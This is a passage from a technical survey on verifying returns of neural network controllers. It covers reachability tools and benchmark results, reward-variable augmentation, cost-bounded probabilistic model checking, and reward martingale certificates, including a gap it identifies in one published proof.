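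This advantage lasts only while the tool keeps the original symbols. If it merges sets or encloses them in a new, simpler set, $z$ has its own range and may need its own symbol, which makes every polynomial longer. A tool that assigns a symbol to every state variable, even one with a known starting value, would have these longer polynomials from the beginning.

Existing tools differ in how they handle the symbols. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe CROWN-Reach, which symbolically combines Taylor models of the plant with linear bounds on the network. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant but zonotopes for the network. In every benchmark for which its developers list settings, they truncate the polynomials at first order in the starting state. With so few coefficients, an extra symbol adds little computation, but the second-order terms of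 a quadratic penalty would go into the error interval.

A known starting value also avoids extra work when a tool splits the initial set. In a quadrotor benchmark, six of the 12 state variables start in intervals and the other six start at exactly 0. CROWN-Reach divides the initial set into 1,024 subsets by splitting four of the six uncertain variables. A reward variable also starts at exactly 0, so adding one would not increase the number of subsets.

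Adding state variables is already routine. JuliaReach's developers model an unknown disturbance in a vehicle benchmark as an extra state variable that stays constant and has an uncertain initial value. The tool verified this benchmark in 7 seconds after splitting the initial set into 21 boxes, without splitting the disturbance.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 edition of the annual ARCH competition for tools that verify neural network control systems. The organisers ran four tools on the same hardware, down from five tools in 2025, when NNV also took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). All 12 benchmarks specify conditions on states, such as keeping a safe distance or reaching a region in time, and none specifies a bound on return. This may be partly because few of the controllers learned from a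 reward. The report mentions reinforcement learning as the training method for only two benchmarks, spacecraft docking and robot navigation, while many of the other networks learned to imitate existing controllers.

The table lists a selection of results. Times are in seconds, and the tool verified the property unless the table says otherwise.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
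|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | conflicting | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | none | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | none | not verified |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | none | 825 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | none | none | unknown |
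| CartPole | 4 | 227, smaller initial set | unknown | none | none |

immrax's entry for attitude control is conflicting because the results table lists the property as falsified while the text describes it as verified. immrax also assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyses a slightly different system. On a single pendulum, the other three tools verified the property, but immrax found a violation under its assumption. CROWN-Reach's result for CartPole appears under the name "Balancing", which seems to be the same task.

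Difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds but could not verify the four-variable docking task. The reachable set it computed for docking grew uncontrollably over the 40-second task, even though the simulated runs looked stable.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the trouble with docking to its nonlinear specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance between the spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares of the state variables. JuliaReach proved the same speed limit in 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, so the size of the initial set also matters.

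JuliaReach succeeded on the quadrotor only with an initial set 100 times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables. It would take a trillion sets of that size to cover the original. CORA verified CartPole only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the volume. Covering the original set would take 81 pieces, three per dimension. At 227 seconds each, verifying them all would take about five hours if the other pieces were no harder to verify.

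The number of control steps also matters. CartPole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times, compared with 50 times for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control makes the computed sets more conservative. A reward variable would also accumulate 500 rewards, each with its own error.

The effect of training is clearest, because the navigation benchmark compares two controllers on the same task. CORA needed 412 seconds for the controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds for the robust controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

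CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA on the quadrotor, and a rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model software cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Compared with these differences, a single extra polynomial probably adds little computing time. A reward variable could still make verification much harder if its range grows quickly, since the tool might then have to split the initial set more finely.

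Refuting a bound often takes much less computation than proving one. CORA first simulates random runs and, if one violates the property, confirms the violation with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulations contain numerical errors. JuliaReach needed 0.4 seconds to find a violation by the other double pendulum controller. The same approach suits reward bounds, because any simulated run also gives a return. A user could look for a run with a return below 90 before starting an hours-long attempt to prove that none exists.

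### Adding up the reward afterwards

If $z$ does not affect the system, a tool can leave it out of the reachability analysis altogether. It computes the sets $\hat X_0, \hat X_1, \dots$ as usual, finds a lower bound on the reward over each one, and adds these bounds up:

$$G(x_0) \;\ge\; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \min_{x \in \hat X_k} r(x)$$

This is sound because every run's state at step $k$ lies in $\hat X_k$, so the reward at that step is at least the minimum over $\hat X_k$. In continuous time, the tool multiplies the lowest reward rate in each time interval by the interval's length. If the reward depends on the command, the tool also needs the range of commands at each step.

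The method works with tools that don't support rewards, and even with sets already computed for a safety proof. It also makes reward functions easy to compare. If a designer doubles the penalty on control effort, the designer needs to repeat only the minimisation and the sum, not the analysis of the network and plant.

The disadvantage, as in the sign-flip example, is that the sum can combine the worst moments of different runs. Suppose a spacecraft makes two burns that use exactly 10 kilograms of fuel in total on every run. The first uses between 2 and 8 kilograms, depending on where the spacecraft starts, and the second uses the rest. The maximum for each burn is 8 kilograms, so adding the maxima gives an upper bound of 16.

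Splitting the initial set recovers some of this loss, as long as the tool adds up the burns separately for each subset. The starts can be divided into three subsets, with first burns of 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 8 kilograms and second burns of 6 to 8, 4 to 6 and 2 to 4 kilograms, respectively. The maxima add up to 12 in every subset, so the overall bound is 12. If the tool merged the subsets after each burn and then added up the maxima, it would get 16 again.

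A goal bonus needs the separate treatment described earlier, because when cars in the set arrive at different times, there is no single step at which all of them earn it. The method also cannot prove claims that link the total to the final state, such as "every run that ends near the edge of the landing pad has used less than 3 litres".

Whether to include $z$ in the analysis depends on how the tool stores its sets. If the tool encloses everything in a box after each step, $z$ loses its link to the state, and including it gives no better bound than adding up the rewards afterwards. If the tool keeps every set as a polynomial in the same starting symbols, it can express each reward in those symbols and add the polynomials after the analysis. In the spacecraft example, the burns would be $5 + 3\alpha$ and $5 - 3\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, and would add up to exactly 10. Adding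 the polynomials afterwards is as precise as including $z$, but the tool has to store them for every step and must not replace the symbols during the analysis.

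## What changes when the system is random?

The bounds so far have to hold for every permitted disturbance, even one that almost never happens. When the disturbances have known probabilities, a tool can also compute how likely a low return is, and the reward variable $z$ makes this a question about reachability. For a run of $N$ steps from the starting state $x_0$,

$$P(\text{return} \ge c \mid x_0) = P(z_N \ge c \mid x_0)$$

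because $z_N$ equals the return on every run. The right-hand side is the probability of reaching a set, the states of the augmented system in which $z$ is at least $c$. If episodes can end early, the set should include only states in which the episode has ended. Repeating the calculation for different values of $c$ gives the whole distribution of returns, and the mean follows from that.

Only the disturbances are random here, so verifying a claim such as "from every start, at least 95 per cent of episodes return 90 or more" still requires a search for the worst start.

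### Equal averages, different risks

Suppose a drone flies for 10 steps and earns 1 point for each step on course and none otherwise. It starts on or off course with equal probability. Under a nimble controller, it switches between the two with probability 0.5 at each step, and under a sluggish one, with probability 0.1. Each controller produces a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

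| | Nimble | Sluggish |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of a return of 0 | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| Chance of a return of 2 or less | 5.5% | 32.2% |

Under either controller the drone is on course with probability 0.5 at every step, so the average rewards are equal at each step, not just in total. But a sluggish drone that is off course usually stays there, so its bad steps tend to fall in the same episode.

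To compute the chances in the table, we follow the probability $p_k(s, z)$ that the drone is in state $s$ with total $z$ after $k$ steps:

$$p_{k+1}(s', z') = \sum_s p_k\bigl(s,\, z' - r(s)\bigr)\,P(s' \mid s)$$

After 10 steps there are 22 pairs to track, two states with 11 possible totals each.

The expected return needs only the two original states. Let $V_k(s)$ be the expected reward over the last $k$ steps, starting from $s$. Then $V_0 = 0$ and

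$$V_k(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

This is the Bellman equation. For the sluggish controller, $V_1$ is 1 on course and 0 off course, and $V_2$ is 1.9 on course and 0.1 off course. The equation can leave out $z$ because points already earned are simply added to the expected total. A drone with 3 points has an expected final total 3 higher than the same drone with none. An equation for the chance of finishing with at least 5 points has to keep $z$, because a drone with 3 points needs 2 more and a drone with none needs 5.

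Haase and Kiefer's *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) gives an everyday example of why the difference matters. If you don't want to be late, walking may be better than waiting for the bus, even if the bus is faster on average.

### Building a finite model

The drone has two states, but a car's position and velocity vary continuously, and most software for computing probabilities exactly needs a finite model. One way to build such a model is to divide the car's states into cells and work out which cells the car can move to from each one. If a cell contains states that lead to different cells, the model keeps each of those destinations as an option without assigning it a probability. The result is a Markov decision process, in which some steps are random and others are choices. During training, the choices in such a process are the controller's actions, but here the controller is fixed,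 and a sound analysis assumes the worst choice at every step.

Random disturbances with continuous distributions need similar treatment. In *Reachability and Reward Checking for Stochastic Timed Automata*, Hahn, Hartmanns and Hermanns (2014) cut each distribution into intervals, give each interval its exact probability, and leave the value within the interval as a choice. For example, an exponentially distributed delay with rate 3 is below 1 with probability 0.95, so by default their method uses two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 1 upwards. The finite model then gives upper bounds on maximum probabilities and expected rewards, and lower bounds on minimum ones.

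The remaining step is to add the reward, traditionally by unfolding, which makes a copy of every state for each possible total. In *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hahn and Hartmanns (2016) describe this as adding a variable $v$ to the model and updating it with $v := v + r$ at every step with reward $r$, which is the same construction as the reward variable. Two histories that reach the same state with the same total have the same prospects, so the model can merge them. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) uses this to reduce an unfolding from doubly exponential to exponential size, merging histories during construction to avoid building the larger version.

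Merging helps only if totals coincide, and with rewards such as $-0.1u^2$ they rarely do. The model can make them coincide by rounding each step's reward down to a multiple of some $\delta$. Each step then loses less than $\delta$, so after $T$ steps the rounded total $\hat z$ satisfies

$$z - T\delta < \hat z \le z$$

If the rounded total reaches $c$, so does the true one. A lower bound on $P(\hat z \ge c)$ is therefore also a lower bound on $P(z \ge c)$. For costs, the model has to round up instead.

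The number of levels is the range of possible totals divided by $\delta$. With a range of 100, 200 steps and a permitted total error of 1, $\delta$ is 1/200 = 0.005, which gives 20,000 levels. Unfolding could then make the model 20,000 times as large. For the same total error, doubling the number of steps doubles the number of levels, or quadruples it if the range of totals also doubles.

The error of 1 is in points of reward, and it can cause a large error in the probability. If every episode returned exactly 90, rounding could push every total just below 90, and the computed chance of reaching 90 would be zero instead of one. Also computing the chance of reaching 89 would reveal the error. When rewards are fractions with a common denominator, it's better to avoid rounding. Hahn and Hartmanns multiply all rewards and the threshold by that denominator, which turns them into whole numbers.

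### How hard it is to stay within a budget

Haase and Kiefer studied the exact version of the problem, in which each step adds a non-negative whole-number cost. They asked whether the total cost on reaching a target stays within a budget with at least a given probability. For a decision process, they asked whether some way of making the choices achieves this.

| Model | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Markov chain without loops | PP-complete |
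| Markov chain | In PSPACE, and hard for a basic problem about arithmetic circuits |
| Decision process without loops | PSPACE-complete |
| Decision process | EXP-complete |

PP is a class of problems about whether a random computation succeeds at least half the time, and it contains all of NP. EXP-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. By contrast, minimising the expected cost takes polynomial time.

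A fixed controller with purely random disturbances, followed for a fixed number of steps, is a Markov chain without loops, because a step counter prevents the system from returning to an earlier state. Even this case is hard. Suppose each of 60 steps adds either zero or a large number specific to that step to a running total, with equal probability. The probability that the final total stays within a bound then depends on how many of the $2^{60}$ combinations have a sum within that bound. Haase and Kiefer's hardness proof uses a counting problem of this kind.

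The difficulty comes from large numbers written in few digits. A budget of 20,000 takes only 15 binary digits, and each further digit doubles the number of levels. The unfolded model can be solved in time polynomial in the budget itself, so 20,000 levels may be manageable even though $2^{60}$ are not. Rounding the rewards therefore avoids the worst of the difficulty, if an approximate threshold is acceptable.

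Haase and Kiefer also consider the reverse problem of finding the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. For returns, this would be the highest threshold that, say, 95 per cent of episodes reach. A binary search finds the smallest budget by solving a modest number of ordinary budget problems.

### Computing the probabilities without the copies

If nothing depends on the accumulated cost, all the copies of the model have the same transitions, so there is no need to store them. Let $V_b(s)$ be the smallest probability of reaching the goal from $s$ at a cost of at most $b$. Outside the goal,

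$$V_b(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V_{b - r(s,a,s')}(s')$$

where $a$ is one of the available choices and $r$ is the cost. The probability is 1 at the goal and 0 for a negative budget. An algorithm can solve this for $b = 0$, then $b = 1$, and so on. Each budget needs the results for only a few smaller ones, so the algorithm can discard the rest. Steps that cost nothing need some care, because $V_b$ then appears on both sides and the algorithm has to iterate.

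The worst choice in a state may depend on how much of the budget remains, and solving each budget separately accounts for this. In a small example by Hahn and Hartmanns, the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.25 with a budget of 0, 0.4 with a budget of 1 and 0.52 with a budget of 2. Achieving these probabilities requires one action while there is budget to spare and another when it is about to run out.

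Hahn and Hartmanns presented three algorithms that avoid unfolding. The table compares the simplest, a version of the calculation above, with building the unfolded model. The comparison covers four communication and coordination protocols.

| Protocol | Budget | States, unfolded | States, not unfolded | Seconds to build unfolded model | Seconds to build and solve without unfolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
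| Retransmission | 630 | 206.9 million | 0.4 million | 826 | 18 |
| Shared channel | 3,695 | 191.1 million | 96,000 | 1,097 | 23 |
| Randomised consensus | 2,653 | 53.9 million | 41,000 | 365 | 37 |
| Exponential backoff | 229 | 44.7 million | 206,000 | 273 | 7 |

The times for the unfolded models do not include computing any probabilities. The new algorithms also produce the probability for every smaller budget without extra computation, so a single analysis gives the distribution of costs up to the chosen budget.

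On the largest backoff model, with 22.2 million states before any unfolding, two of the algorithms exceeded 30 minutes and the third ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. The algorithms work only with rewards of 0 and 1, so they replace a reward of 200 units with a chain of 200 steps. A very small $\delta$ can therefore still make the model much larger.

Each additional budget multiplies the number of states that unfolding creates, so budgets of 1,000 units each for fuel and time increase it by a factor of about a million. *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2020) extends the budget-by-budget calculation to this case. Each combination of remaining fuel and remaining time gives a problem about the size of the original model, and the algorithm solves these problems in an order that ensures the results needed for each one are ready. An early implementation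 used up to 5 gigabytes of memory on the problems it finished, compared with up to 36 for unfolding. Unfolding was sometimes faster for small budgets because it includes only combinations that can occur.

In *Multi-Cost-Bounded Reachability Analysis of POMDPs*, Bork, Katoen and colleagues study the related problem of choosing actions when the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Verifying a fixed controller with a noisy sensor doesn't require solving that problem, because the sensor noise can be modeled as another random disturbance.

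### Rewards in probabilistic hybrid automata

A probabilistic hybrid automaton is a hybrid automaton whose jumps can have random outcomes. *Model Checking Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Hahn, 2012) extends these automata with rewards, and *Rewarding probabilistic hybrid automata* (Hahn and Hermanns, 2013) also covers this extension. In one of Hahn's examples, a thermostat alternates between heating and cooling and occasionally checks itself. Each check leads to an error with probability 0.05.

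Hahn's method adds two variables to the model, which track the reward accumulated and the time elapsed since the last jump. Each jump adds the accumulated reward to the total and resets both variables to zero. An existing tool for ordinary hybrid automata then divides the states into finitely many abstract states, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest reward that a jump from each can add. A version of the Bellman equation uses these values to bound the expected total.

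For the thermostat, a model with 102 abstract states gave a lower bound of 45.3 time units on the minimal expected time until an error, and one with 93,979 states gave 62.7. A model with 156,864 states took nearly two hours to build and gave a slightly worse bound of 62.6, so a finer division does not always help.

Because of the resets, Hahn's two variables never hold the total for the whole run, so this method bounds expected values but not return probabilities. To bound return probabilities, a user could leave out the reset and apply the thesis's separate method for reachability probabilities to the set where $z \ge c$. Each abstract state would then also have to cover a range of totals, which would probably make the number of abstract states much larger.

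The probability that accumulated reward meets a bound can be harder to compute than the expected reward, even for systems whose only continuous variables are clocks. Hahn and Hartmanns report that the expected total reward is computable for probabilistic timed automata. The probability of reaching a target within a cost budget is also computable if the cost is elapsed time or comes only from jumps. But the problem is undecidable if the cost can accumulate at different rates in different modes. Without randomness, the minimum cost of reaching a target is computable even with such rates.

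A bound from one of these finite models does not show how far it is from the true value. In *Game-based Abstraction and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hybrid Systems*, Hahn, Norman and colleagues therefore separate the system's own choices from those that arise only because the model merges states. They treat the latter as the moves of an extra player in a game. The game gives a lower bound when this player minimizes the result and an upper bound when it maximizes the result. The method covers reachability probabilities and long-run average rewards. If the two bounds on $P(z \ge c)$ were 0.60 and 0.98, for example, the user would know that the model was too coarse to judge the controller.

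### What this means for learned controllers

None of the examples above has a neural network controller. The main extra step in verifying one is to find which commands the network can issue in each cell. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this and builds a Markov decision process from the results, but uses it to bound the probability of failure, not the return.

In Mountain Car, a return of at least 90 means reaching the goal with penalties of at most 10, and Hahn and Hartmanns compute probabilities of this kind. Julian and Kochenderfer's grid for a car without random disturbances has 341,523 cells, about as many as the retransmission protocol has states before unfolding. Each of their network's three commands would incur a penalty of 0 or 0.1 under Verisig's reward, so a budget of 100 units of 0.1 would represent the limit of 10 exactly. If someone added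 random disturbances to this model, the budget-by-budget calculation would probably be feasible.

Continuous commands would make verification much harder. With the 0.001-point levels considered earlier for a grid of this size, a single penalty could be up to 100 units. Even without unfolding, Hahn and Hartmanns' chains could then increase the model to 34 million states, about one and a half times the size of the model their algorithms could not finish.

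Coarse cells can also make the result useless. If the car seems able to stay in a cell forever, as in the cells that Julian and Kochenderfer had to subdivide, the worst case is that it always stays, so the computed probability of reaching the goal from that cell is zero.

The closest tool in the survey by Marzari and colleagues checks temporal logic properties on an abstraction of the network. They rate it only partly ready for use with reinforcement learning. They warn that combining the model with the property can make the model exponentially larger, which rules out long horizons and systems with many state variables.

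Newer probabilistic methods mostly deal with unsafe behaviour. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when its input is random. That range covers a single decision, whereas a return depends on the whole loop between controller and system. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) uses samples and statistical error bounds to estimate how often controllers with memory behave unsafely.

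*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to a bound on accumulated reward. It draws 2,000 random starting states for a simulated vehicle and tries to prove for each one that the vehicle stays in its lane for a given number of steps. The results give a lower confidence bound on the probability that a random start is safe. The paper also reports accumulated reward, but only for 200-step simulations from 100 starts.

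Each step earns a reward of $1 - \min(1, |d|/\beta)$, where $d$ is the vehicle's distance from the intended path and $\beta$ is the largest distance allowed. The safety proofs show that the vehicle stays within $\beta$, which implies nothing useful about reward because the formula gives every vehicle at least 0. A proof that the vehicle stays within $\beta/2$ would guarantee at least 0.5 per step, or 100 over 200 steps. The same procedure could also add a variable for accumulated reward and try to prove a minimum return from each sampled start, which would give a confidence bound on the probability of a low return.

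Other approaches avoid finite models. Reward martingales bound the expected return of neural network controllers directly. Conformal prediction ranks sampled runs to bound the outcome of the next one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the conformal methods.

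## Can a reward bound be proved without the extra variable?

A reward bound can be proved without adding a variable to the model by using a certificate, a function that bounds the reward still to come from each state. Finding such a function is the hard part, but once it is found, the proof requires checking only one step of the closed loop from every state the system can visit.

Take a deterministic closed loop with cost $c(x)$ at each step, and write $x^+$ for the state that follows $x$. Suppose a function $V$ is never negative and satisfies

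$$V(x^+) \le V(x) - c(x)$$

Then the total cost of a run from $x_0$ is at most $V(x_0)$. To prove this, rewrite the condition as $c(x_k) \le V(x_k) - V(x_{k+1})$ and add it up over $N$ steps. Every intermediate value of $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k) \;\le\; V(x_0) - V(x_N) \;\le\; V(x_0)$$

The final bound does not depend on $N$, so it holds at every horizon. If costs are never negative, it also holds for the infinite sum.

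In the halving-distance example, where $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$ and each step costs $x_k^2$, the function $V(x) = \tfrac43 x^2$ bounds the total cost without the extra variable. One step reduces it to $\tfrac13 x^2$, which is $V(x) - x^2$. For $x_0 = 2$, the bound is $\tfrac{16}{3}$, or about 5.33, which equals the true cost over an infinite horizon. The first three steps cost 5.25, and all the remaining steps cost $V(x_3)$, or about 0.083.

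A certificate doesn't have to be exact. $V(x) = 2x^2$ also satisfies the condition, but it falls by $1.5x^2$ at each step when a fall of $x^2$ would be enough. The extra $0.5x^2$ adds up over the run, so the bound starting from $x = 2$ is 8 instead of 5.33.

The proof still uses the accumulated cost $z$. The condition on $V$ implies that $V(x_k) + z_k$ never increases, which is a claim about the augmented system. But $z$ cancels when we compare one step with the next, so a tool never has to compute a range for it.

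### Rewards that depend only on the endpoints

Some rewards are differences, $r_k = \varphi(x_{k+1}) - \varphi(x_k)$ for some function $\varphi$. The return is then $\varphi(x_N) - \varphi(x_0)$. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its charger, earns a point for each metre it gets closer and loses one for each metre it moves away. Whatever route it takes, its return is 10 minus its final distance. "The return is at least 9" is therefore the same claim as "the robot ends within 1 metre of the charger", which an ordinary reachability tool can check.

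The right $\varphi$ can be less obvious. In the sign-flip example, $x_{k+1} = -x_k$ and the reward can be $x_k^3$. Then $\varphi(x) = -\tfrac12 x^3$ works, because $\varphi(-x) - \varphi(x) = x^3$. All states are between −1 and 1, so $\varphi$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the return is between −1 and 1 at any horizon. This bound holds even if the tool doesn't record which start led to which final state. Adding up intervals gave −100 to 100 after 100 steps.

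With a discount factor $\gamma$, the reward must have the form $\gamma\varphi(x_{k+1}) - \varphi(x_k)$, and the return is $\gamma^N\varphi(x_N) - \varphi(x_0)$. Designers often add a term like this to a reward to speed up learning. A verifier can remove that term, bound the rest of the return and then add back the endpoint terms.

In principle, any deterministic cost with a finite total can be written as such a difference. If $V^*(x)$ is the total future cost from $x$, then $c(x) = V^*(x) - V^*(x^+)$. In reinforcement learning, $V^*$ is called the controller's value function. It is rarely known exactly, but an approximation can be good enough because a certificate only has to satisfy an inequality.

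### Reward martingales

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, extend this idea to expected returns. In their systems the plant and the network are deterministic but the sensors are noisy, so the controller issues the command $\pi(x+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is random. For a function $h$ of the state, they define the pre-expectation as the reward for the current step plus the expected value of $h$ after it:

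$$\mathrm{pre}_h(x) = r(x) + \mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl[h\bigl(f(x, \pi(x+\delta))\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ gives the plant's next state. In terminal states, where the episode has ended, $\mathrm{pre}_h(x)$ is just $h(x)$. An upper reward supermartingale is a function with $\mathrm{pre}_h(x) \le h(x)$ in every non-terminal state, and a lower reward submartingale has $\mathrm{pre}_h(x) \ge h(x)$ there. Both must stay between two constants $K$ and $K'$ in the terminal states. The expected return from $x_0$ then satisfies

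$$\mathbb{E}[G] \le h(x_0) - K \ \text{ (upper)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G] \ge h(x_0) - K' \ \text{ (lower)}$$

For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it docks. Its chance $p$ of docking at the next step depends on its position but is always between 0.2 and 0.5. Let $h$ be −5 before docking and 0 afterwards. Before docking, the pre-expectation is $-1 - 5(1-p)$, which is at least −5 whenever $p \ge 0.2$, so the expected return is at least −5. With −2 in place of −5, the same calculation proves an upper bound of −2, and neither proof depends on where the robot goes.

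To prove the upper bound, Zhi and colleagues define $Y_k = h(x_k) + z_k$, the certificate's value plus the accumulated reward. Given everything up to step $k$, the expected value of $Y_{k+1}$ is $z_k + \mathrm{pre}_h(x_k)$, which is at most $Y_k$. The optional stopping theorem extends this from fixed steps to the random time $T$ when the episode ends, so $\mathbb{E}[Y_T] \le h(x_0)$. Since $Y_T = h(x_T) + G$ and $h(x_T) \ge K$, the expected return is at most $h(x_0) - K$. The reward variable therefore appears in the proof, but the computation uses only $h$ and single-step rewards.

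The definition is slightly inconsistent with the model, because it uses the reward for the command that the controller would issue without noise, while the model's return depends on the noisy command. This makes no difference if the reward is the same at every step. Otherwise, the expectation should include the reward as well.

The theorem assumes that episodes have a finite expected length and that $h$ changes by a bounded amount at each step. Without termination, the lower bound can be false. For example, if a system earns nothing and never stops, setting $h$ to 90 in every non-terminal state and 0 in terminal states satisfies all the conditions on $h$ and gives a lower bound of 90, although the actual reward is 0. Zhi and colleagues therefore check termination first, using a separate certificate whose expected value must fall by a fixed amount at every step.

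This assumption does not suit every task. A standard CartPole episode ends when the pole falls or when time runs out. A controller that never drops the pole satisfies the assumption only if the model includes the time limit, which would require a step counter as an extra state variable.

### The tail bound and a gap in its proof

Zhi and colleagues also bound the probability of returns outside the certified range. For a threshold $c$ above the upper bound on the expected return, their theorem states that

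$$P(G \ge c) \;\le\; \alpha + \beta e^{-\gamma c^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of the proof and not a discount factor. A matching formula covers returns below the lower bound, which is the more useful direction for a claim like "at most 5 per cent of episodes return less than 90". The term $\alpha$ covers episodes longer than some number of steps $n^*$, and it requires the chance of a long episode to shrink exponentially with its length. The other term comes from Hoeffding's inequality for martingales, which limits how far a process can drift when each step changes it by a bounded amount.

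The published proof of this theorem has a gap. It bounds the change in $Y$ over an episode of up to $n^*$ steps by the change over a single step, but many small changes can add up to a large one. For example, in a fair game of 100 rounds where a player wins or loses 1 point each round, the one-step formula gives an upper bound of about $10^{-87}$ on the chance of finishing at least 20 points ahead, but the true chance is nearly 3 per cent. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 100 rounds gives a valid upper bound of 13.5 per cent.

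The repair is to divide the exponent by $n^*$, which makes the bound much weaker for long episodes. The tail bounds plotted in the experiments enclose the simulated frequencies, but they are not guarantees if they were calculated with the published constants. The bounds on the expected return don't depend on this step.

### Training and checking a candidate

Zhi and colleagues represent $h$ as a neural network with three layers of 200 neurons and search for it in a loop:

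1. They cover the state space with a grid and train $h$ on the grid points. The training loss penalises violations of the conditions, using sampled noise to estimate the expectation. It also pushes $h$ at the starting states towards the best or worst return seen in simulation, because the bounds would otherwise be loose.
2. A checker tests the conditions rigorously. It bounds $h$ on the terminal states with interval arithmetic, and it encloses the expected next value by dividing the noise into cells.
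3. If the check fails, the states that violate a condition join the training data, the grid becomes finer, and training resumes. After 60 minutes the answer is "unknown".

Checking grid points is not enough by itself, because the condition must also hold between them. The checker therefore demands a safety margin, calculated from the grid spacing $\tau$ and the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, plant and controller:

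$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[h(\text{next state})] \;\le\; h(x) - r_{\max} - \tau L_h\bigl(1 + L_f(1 + L_\pi)\bigr)$$

This condition uses the largest possible reward $r_{\max}$ at every point instead of the actual reward. Any certified upper bound is therefore at least $r_{\max}$ times the expected number of steps, and any certified lower bound is at most the smallest reward times that number. This doesn't loosen the bounds when every step earns the same reward, as in the standard CartPole task and the Mountain Car version with discrete commands. But the smallest reward in the Verisig study is −0.1, so the lower bound could never be positive unless the user added the goal bonus separately. Using the actual reward at each grid point, with a margin for how fast it varies, would remove this problem.

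The margin also assumes that the controller is Lipschitz, and several of the tested controllers are not. The networks for CartPole and Mountain Car choose among discrete commands, so their output jumps. Random noise smooths out these jumps on average, so a valid margin probably exists. However, it would have to be calculated from the noise distribution instead of $L_\pi$.

### What the experiments found

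The experiments cover CartPole, Mountain Car, and B1 and B2, two benchmarks with two state variables each, taken from the work on the improved version of Verisig. For each starting state, Zhi and colleagues simulated 200 episodes and compared the average return with the certified bounds. In their plots, the upper and lower bounds lie close to the simulated averages. For Mountain Car, stronger noise lowered the returns but left the gap between the bounds about the same.

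The table gives the time to train and check one certificate, for controllers trained on ordinary continuous states. The units appear to be seconds.

| Task | State variables | Sensor noise | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | Gaussian, deviation 0.1 | 2,076 | 2,302 |
| CartPole | 4 | Uniform, ±0.2 | 1,427 | 1,658 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | Uniform, ±0.1 | 1,240 | not given |
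| B1 | 2 | Gaussian, deviation 0.3 | 623 | 1,036 |
| B1 | 2 | Uniform, ±0.5 | 647 | 1,225 |
| B2 | 2 | Uniform, ±0.1 | 1,419 | not given |

(A second table in the study lists 1,427 for the upper bound on B1 with Gaussian noise. That row is identical to a CartPole row, so it is probably a copying error.)

A coarser grid did not save time. For Mountain Car, increasing the spacing from 0.01 to 0.014 raised the total time from 1,240 to 3,484, because the larger margin required two more rounds of training. With a spacing of 0.04, the searches for CartPole, B1 and B2 timed out.

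Some of the controllers issue one fixed command in each region of states. For these, Zhi and colleagues calculated the probability of each command and obtained the expectation without interval arithmetic. This cut the total time by up to 35 per cent.

### Cost certificates since 2025

Most recent work on checking neural certificates concerns stability and safety, but two papers from 2026 prove bounds on cost.

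Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, certify discounted quadratic costs for neural network controllers of linear plants. With discount factor $\beta$, the condition becomes $\beta V(x^+) \le V(x) - c(x)$, and they look for a quadratic $V$. They replace each neuron with the requirement that its output lie between two straight lines through the origin. Finding $V$ then means solving a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers handle well and which needs no grid.

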